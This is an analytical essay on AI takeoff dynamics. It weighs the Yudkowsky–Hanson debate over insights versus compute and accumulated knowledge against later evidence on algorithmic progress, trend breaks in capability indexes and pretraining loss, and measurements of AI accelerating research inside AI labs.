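How a takeoff unfolds depends partly on what AI still lacks. If only a few ideas are missing, one project could find them suddenly and use them on computers it already has. If progress depends mainly on scale and accumulated knowledge, it requires chips, data and money, which other people can see and also obtain. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about which was the case between 2008 and 2011, and there is now much more evidence on this question than on most of their debate.

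### Deep ideas or a large store of knowledge

Yudkowsky thought AI mostly needed better algorithms. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them would be very important. He also roughly estimated that a mind of about human intelligence could probably run on an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", so he rejected the argument that human-level AI had to wait until computers were as powerful as brains.

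Hanson thought powerful new designs were rare and mostly rearranged old ones. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from enormous computing resources and "content", his term for the knowledge and skills a mind has accumulated.

Hanson saw promise in Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began after concluding from EURISKO that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Cyc's staff write facts about the world by hand, in a form of logic that a program can reason with. For example, they record that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion reasonable, and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought.

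Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc bogus. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc might do little more than count.

### Why each was partly wrong

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It grew to about 25 million statements, but the leading AI systems work without them. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

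But the systems that succeeded instead also depend on human knowledge. Language models learn facts, styles and ways of reasoning from a large share of everything people have written. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. So Hanson was right that content would matter, but wrong about how AI would get it.

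Yudkowsky had expected that a good enough design could do without much of this knowledge. He saw support for this in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow programs to improve quickly without much content. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own training data by playing against itself. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a much more complicated game, started by imitating human players. General-purpose AI has relied even more heavily on human writing.

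Hanson was also much closer on compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used an old idea, the neural network. Running it on graphics chips let its developers train a far larger network than before in about a week. Over the next eight years, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, an increase of about 65,000-fold.

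The desktop estimate is harder to judge, because it concerned the computer needed to run a mind, not to develop one. A good desktop of 2008 could do perhaps 50 billion operations a second. Training a leading model now takes more than ten trillion trillion operations, which would take that desktop over six million years. Nobody has ruled out that some undiscovered design could run a mind on such a machine. But AI development has used enormous amounts of compute, which would have greatly surprised anyone who expected developers to find such a design without it.

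### Splitting progress into its parts

Since then, researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from better methods. Some of the newest evidence separates pretraining from later training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from later training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer.

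Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (the 95 per cent interval was 35 to 75 per cent). This suggests that about half of the progress came from outside pretraining, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

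OpenAI's pretraining loss began to improve again in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has since fallen about seven times faster than in the previous four years. The loss curve alone does not show why. A forum user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research to a large amount of available compute. If so, the sudden improvement came from both accumulated research and more compute.

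Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much training data and model design each contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly available recipe for building a language model and a publicly available collection of text. They trained small models using different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, while better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold.

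The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to select the text that would help a model most. This is another example of what Hanson called content, though much of the improvement came from choosing the text more carefully. Selecting from a fixed stock of writing can bring only limited gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for new data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

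These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Better designs also let developers train much larger models without training failing, a benefit that mostly doesn't show up in small experiments. Multiplying the separate gains from the two kinds of improvement gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han's figure for both together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about fifteenfold over the six years.

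Compute looks more important in comparisons between leading models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from 2022 to 2025, adjusting for who developed each one and when. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. This helps explain why some models were ahead of others. It is less informative about why the whole field improved, because anything that all developers learned at the same time would count as an effect of the date.

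Estimates of the overall rate of improvement vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an even higher rate from how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found a much lower rate.

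| Estimate | Fall in training compute needed, per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Public data and recipes for small models, 2019–2025 |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold (80 per cent range: 2 to 50) | All training, including reinforcement learning |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with a known level of ability, 2023–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |

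Matching an existing model is easier than reaching its level first, partly because a small model can learn from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree without supporting one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that all imply a three- or fourfold improvement a year, and argues that two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

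The 2024 study found that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade, while training compute had grown about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the progress and methods for the rest, assuming that the two contributed separately.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small transformers, replacing modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older network it replaced. All the improvements together made the transformer only 7.9 times more efficient at this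 scale. Even with published estimates for some methods they had not tested, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 gives an estimated efficiency gain of about 350-fold from the switch to transformers and about 3,360-fold from all the methods together.

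The scaling law L = E + aC^(−b) shows how this can happen. If a new method has a larger b than an old one, its loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps increasing. Suppose b is 0.075 for the old method and 0.1 for the new one. The ratio of the old method's compute, C, to the compute the new method needs for the same loss then grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.075/0.1), or C^0.25. A ten-thousandfold increase in C makes this ratio ten times larger.

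A developer could therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with the same design. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with a slightly simpler transformer, they stay exactly twice as efficient from year to year, so the measured progress is zero. The first comparison counts part of the benefit of buying more chips as an improvement in algorithms.

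This matters for the software-only explosions discussed in the previous section. With a fixed number of chips, some past gains might not have happened, and new methods might be harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed changes in language models since about 2017 and concluded that the most important ones had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A researcher with few chips might miss a method that looks useless in a small experiment but works very well in a large one.

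Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks its effect is small. If a company compares its current methods with those of a few months ago, it has had little time to increase its compute, so almost all of the improvement it measures must come from the new methods. The benefit of larger scale would distort a comparison with methods from ten years earlier much more. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

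The evidence for such large gains at scale is also limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 operations and extrapolated the results to more than 10^22, over 100,000 times as many. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Ho notes in the Epoch AI article that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, a pattern that better data would explain more easily than gains from scale would.

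### The case for a few simple ideas

The same history can also support Yudkowsky, because it looks more like progress through a few insights than through thousands of small improvements. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Most of the rest comes from a 2022 finding that developers should increase the size of a model and the amount of training text in equal proportion.

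Reinforcement learning for reasoning is another simple idea with large effects. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a recent speed-up on three of four measures of ability to reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning could not have worked nearly as well on the language models of ten years earlier. A model that solves one problem in a million needs about a million attempts to get one success to learn from, whereas a model that solves one in twenty needs about twenty. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the method began to work partly because models trained on text had become good enough to earn some reward. The idea was simple, but it needed a model that already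 contained a great deal of human knowledge.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, which lets a network draw on any part of a long text. This fits both Yudkowsky's view that a valuable idea can go unnoticed and Hanson's view that new designs mostly rearrange old ones.

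Better ideas might also have made much of the compute unnecessary. Yudkowsky has blamed the recent reliance on compute on researchers' limitations rather than on any basic fact about computer science. People learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads, so much more efficient learning is clearly possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Developers in 2020 could therefore have gotten much more from their chips, though they would have needed the later methods and data, some of which may have depended on larger models.

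Having the transformer in 2008 would have helped, but probably not enough to produce a human-level mind on a desktop computer. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which a 2008 desktop could in principle have completed in weeks, the transformer was roughly eight to thirty times more efficient than an LSTM. They estimated a much larger advantage only at the scale of 2023. A completely different design might do better, but nobody has found one.

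The record supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky on what AI progress would require, although Yudkowsky was right that hand-written facts would not produce it and that a few ideas could matter a great deal. So far, those ideas have needed large amounts of compute and human-written text to have much effect, so a small project with ordinary computers is unlikely to leap ahead. This need for resources is a weaker reason to rule out a leap by a large AI company. A company that already had the chips and data could apply an idea as good as the transformer at full scale within months, without buying anything its competitors would notice.

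## Smooth curves or sudden jumps in measured AI ability

If a company applied an idea as good as the transformer at full scale, its next model should score well above the earlier trend. Researchers have looked for such jumps, first in much older technologies and then in AI. They measure a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the time it took.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

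AI Impacts studied more than three dozen technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. In the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, the energy released by a kilogram of explosive had doubled less than twice. Nuclear weapons then doubled it about eleven times in one step, which would have taken roughly 7,000 years at the old rate.

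AI Impacts looked for jumps and included some trends because people had suggested that they contained one, so a technology picked at random is presumably less likely to show a jump than those in its sample.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only a little over a decade ahead if their growth rate was already rising along a hyperbolic curve. Similarly, someone who thinks AI progress has been accelerating all along will find fewer jumps in the same data than someone who fits a straight line.

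### The dispute over emergent abilities

The first big argument about jumps in language models was about abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, rather than as time passes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it but small ones don't, and the small models' scores couldn't have been used to predict it. In three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks with the same pattern.

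Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3 per cent of the answers right. At 70 per cent per digit it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59 per cent. Steady improvement per digit therefore produces a test score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rises mostly disappeared. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests came from just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

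This criticism does not apply to all of the jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a particular level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The scoring argument explains where many of the jumps came from, but they still matter, because a person who needs the answer to a sum can't use one with only four of its five digits correct. The argument also helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which gradual measure to watch and how high it must go before the model becomes useful.

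### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it has no maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the earliest figures, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figures for Claude models.

| Model | Released | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
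| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 revision of the measure, puts it at about three and a half months for models released since 2024. A doubling time of three and a half months rather than seven means that time horizons grow about tenfold a year instead of threefold.

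The step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like the largest, with four and a half doublings in about a year. At the old rate, these would have taken more than two and a half years. But the same proportional increase in how long a task takes people can add very different amounts of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and thirty minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for the AIs. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent leap in 2024 probably comes from models passing through this easier range.

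The faster trend does not depend on that stretch alone. It also holds above the thirty-minute mark, where the horizon grew from an hour and a half with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least sixteen hours with Mythos Preview fourteen months later, doubling about every four months.

The trend is also more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including the tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

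*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will be temporary. It argues that companies got quick gains in 2024 and 2025 from reinforcement learning, which had until then used only a small share of their compute. Once it takes up a large share, they can no longer increase it tenfold cheaply. Two years of the faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, equivalent to two extra years of progress. One reader of the essay pointed to an early sign of a slowdown. With horizons measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50, progress seemed to return to its earlier rate after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

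METR has struggled to follow the trend further because it is running out of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the revised task set as nearly saturated by February, before Mythos Preview came out. METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reported that abilities useful for AI research were still improving quickly but had become harder to measure. METR now also has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

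### The change of slope in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar speed-up. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. Progress was especially fast in the first few months. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. Both scores are uncertain by a few points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

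In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether a jump or a smooth acceleration described the record better. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. A pair of straight lines worked best for the index, for METR's time horizons and for a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data cannot rule out a gradual speed-up.

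A fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems, followed a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions unlike those companies train them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this test. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as much.

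The industry's best score can also hide changes at individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's barely changed that year and then roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up mostly brought it level with OpenAI and then slightly ahead, so the industry as a whole did not speed up a second time. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was later to train reasoning models at a large scale. If so, one company's progress can jump while the field as a whole continues on the same trend.

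### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, is the clearest recent example of a single model scoring above its trend. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, it scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. A ten-year jump would have required a score 136 points above the line.

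A five-month jump is small by historical standards, but it might have been the start of a faster trend. Anthropic's estimates of the new slope varied widely depending on where the trend began. Progress had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. The second estimate relies almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

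Mythos Preview may also be less exceptional compared with other companies' models. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not given the model an official score, but that outsiders' estimates put it roughly on the trend that began in 2024. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so a leap over its own earlier models could have been a return to the front.

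Later Anthropic models suggest more than a one-time jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AECI had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well. The error bars are so wide that a single straight line might also fit. dprkay adds that indexes of this kind may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

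### The break in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code and Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that it has since fallen below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave a probability of about 37 per cent to the piece of code that came next. At a loss of 0.76, that probability is 47 per cent.

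Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which gives their figure of a sevenfold acceleration. This break is much larger than the one in either capability index, although OpenAI's loss fell over several models rather than all at once.

The factor depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR has since given a range of four to ten. The loss was also nearly flat for much of the earlier period. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the autumn of 2026, it fell by 0.05 to 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is only about three times the long-run average.

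Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. A change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for a model to predict, may also have distorted the curve. After GPT-4, OpenAI began using longer pieces, which are harder to predict. If it did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later break look sharper. The tokenizer change would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026, because the newer tokenizer had been in use for well over a year by then.

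One explanation for the fall is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. OpenAI was using far more AI for coding by mid-2026. But the first model after the break came out around March, and its developers must have done much of the research for it in 2025.

gw thinks that the explanation to beat is OpenAI's two-year delay in scaling up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described that model, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders think that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to train on a larger scale again. This accounts well for both the flat stretch and the sudden drop that followed. It does not show that AI contributed nothing, especially to the later models.

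Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If that chart shows that each model's loss is about what we would expect from its compute, OpenAI mostly trained on a larger scale. If the loss is much lower, the company found better methods, though the chart could not show whether people or AI had found them.

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Because each company measures loss on different text, the slopes of the two curves are comparable but their values are not. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. This fits gw's explanation for the sharpness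 of OpenAI's break, but a delay at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic sped up as well.

Anthropic has not released the last three models on its curve, which date from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is much more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The report also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. Enormous training runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's progress this year, though McCandlish's figure does not cover the unreleased models.

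### Why the loss and the indexes disagree

If loss measured ability well, ECI and METR's MCI should also have turned upwards in early 2026, but neither did. Figures from Kaplan's article, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show that loss and ability indexes are only loosely connected.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
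| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

In a note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested why the indexes stayed on trend when the loss did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their explanation, which is that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. The benchmarks behind ECI and MCI let a model write as much as is useful, so either kind of progress raises the score.

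Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, better reasoning adds 12 points and better pretraining adds 2. In 2026, reasoning adds 4 and pretraining adds 10. The pretraining loss suddenly starts to fall much faster, but the index keeps rising by 14 points a year. METR's researchers presented this as a hypothesis and have not shown that the two contributions offset each other so neatly, which would be something of a coincidence. But the claim that better reasoning drove most of the earlier gains has good support, since OpenAI's loss hardly moved while its reasoning models improved enormously.

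### Mathematics

A steady rise on an index can also bring a sudden change in what AI can do, and mathematics is the best example so far. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school competition, which was less than the 37.5 a student would have got for leaving every question blank. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 12 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a harder competition in the same series, while o1 solved 74 per cent with about the same pretraining loss. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the problems in all these competitions were ones that people had already solved.

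In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Three and a half years earlier, AI had scored worse than a blank answer sheet would have. According to Pachocki, the groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Neither ECI nor MCI had turned upwards earlier in 2026.

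One bad step can make a long proof fail, so small improvements in reliability matter a great deal. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, each with the same chance of error, and a computer can check whether the finished proof is correct. The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the error rate.

| Chance of error at each step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
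| 4 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 13 per cent | almost certain |
| 0.5 per cent | 37 per cent | almost certain |

The error rate halves at each step, but with 100 attempts, one halving makes a nearly hopeless problem likely to be solved. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may lack the same idea every time, so the true change would be less abrupt. Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a developer can run thousands and keep the one that passes the check. For work that is not easy to check, the single-attempt column is more relevant, and it shows a slower change.

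This record partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The largest changes on the broad indexes have been roughly a doubling of the rate of progress and, for one model, a lead of a few months, and Yudkowsky's kind of takeoff would need far larger changes. But Yudkowsky also argued that progress could look smooth on a graph while its effects arrived suddenly, and that is more or less what happened in mathematics. The number of famous problems solved by AI had to rise from zero at some point, so the first solution was bound to look like a jump, but it was harder to predict when it would come.

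Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the rate since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at that level. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where the existing abilities would fall on it.

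## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses both fell faster in 2026, but a loss curve cannot show whether people or AI made the improvements. Researchers have to look at how the companies work to find out. Staff estimates of their own productivity are the easiest evidence to collect but the least reliable.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Using AI increased the time tasks took by about 20 per cent, though the developers thought it had reduced it by about 20 per cent. The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date, and METR's Thomas Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to the developers' inexperience with them.

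METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up, and it could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

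Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75. But if the developer withholds those five tasks from the trial, the results will show no gain. METR therefore thinks the new trial probably underestimated the benefit.

In a survey of engineers and researchers that METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI had made people three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. The gap makes sense, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise do. For example, AI can save days of work on a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, but nobody would have spent days making it by hand. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers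 in METR's trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to suspect that the later figures are too high as well.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for more precise definitions and outside interviewers.

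### More code and more AI-led work

Anthropic's company records, which don't depend on people's impressions, show that the amount of code each engineer added to its codebase per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

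Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra work would also never have been done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have tried. People also now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

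Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads, a measure it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and grouped them into 378 narrow types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

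Claude may overestimate its own role, and a share of the work does not measure speed. Even if the 26 per cent took no time, the company would finish the same work only about 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the rest. It probably did, since AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, but the index does not measure by how much.

Tests of research skill suggest that AI is much better at running an experiment than at choosing one. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what to do next. An AI judge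 that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI suggestions in only about 20 per cent.

OpenAI tracks many of the same things. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use AI agents, how they spend their time, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. OpenAI concludes that agents are accelerating its research but still perform unevenly.

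### What the extra code implies

Kwa estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers work if they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output is (code)^½ × (other work)^½, so eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

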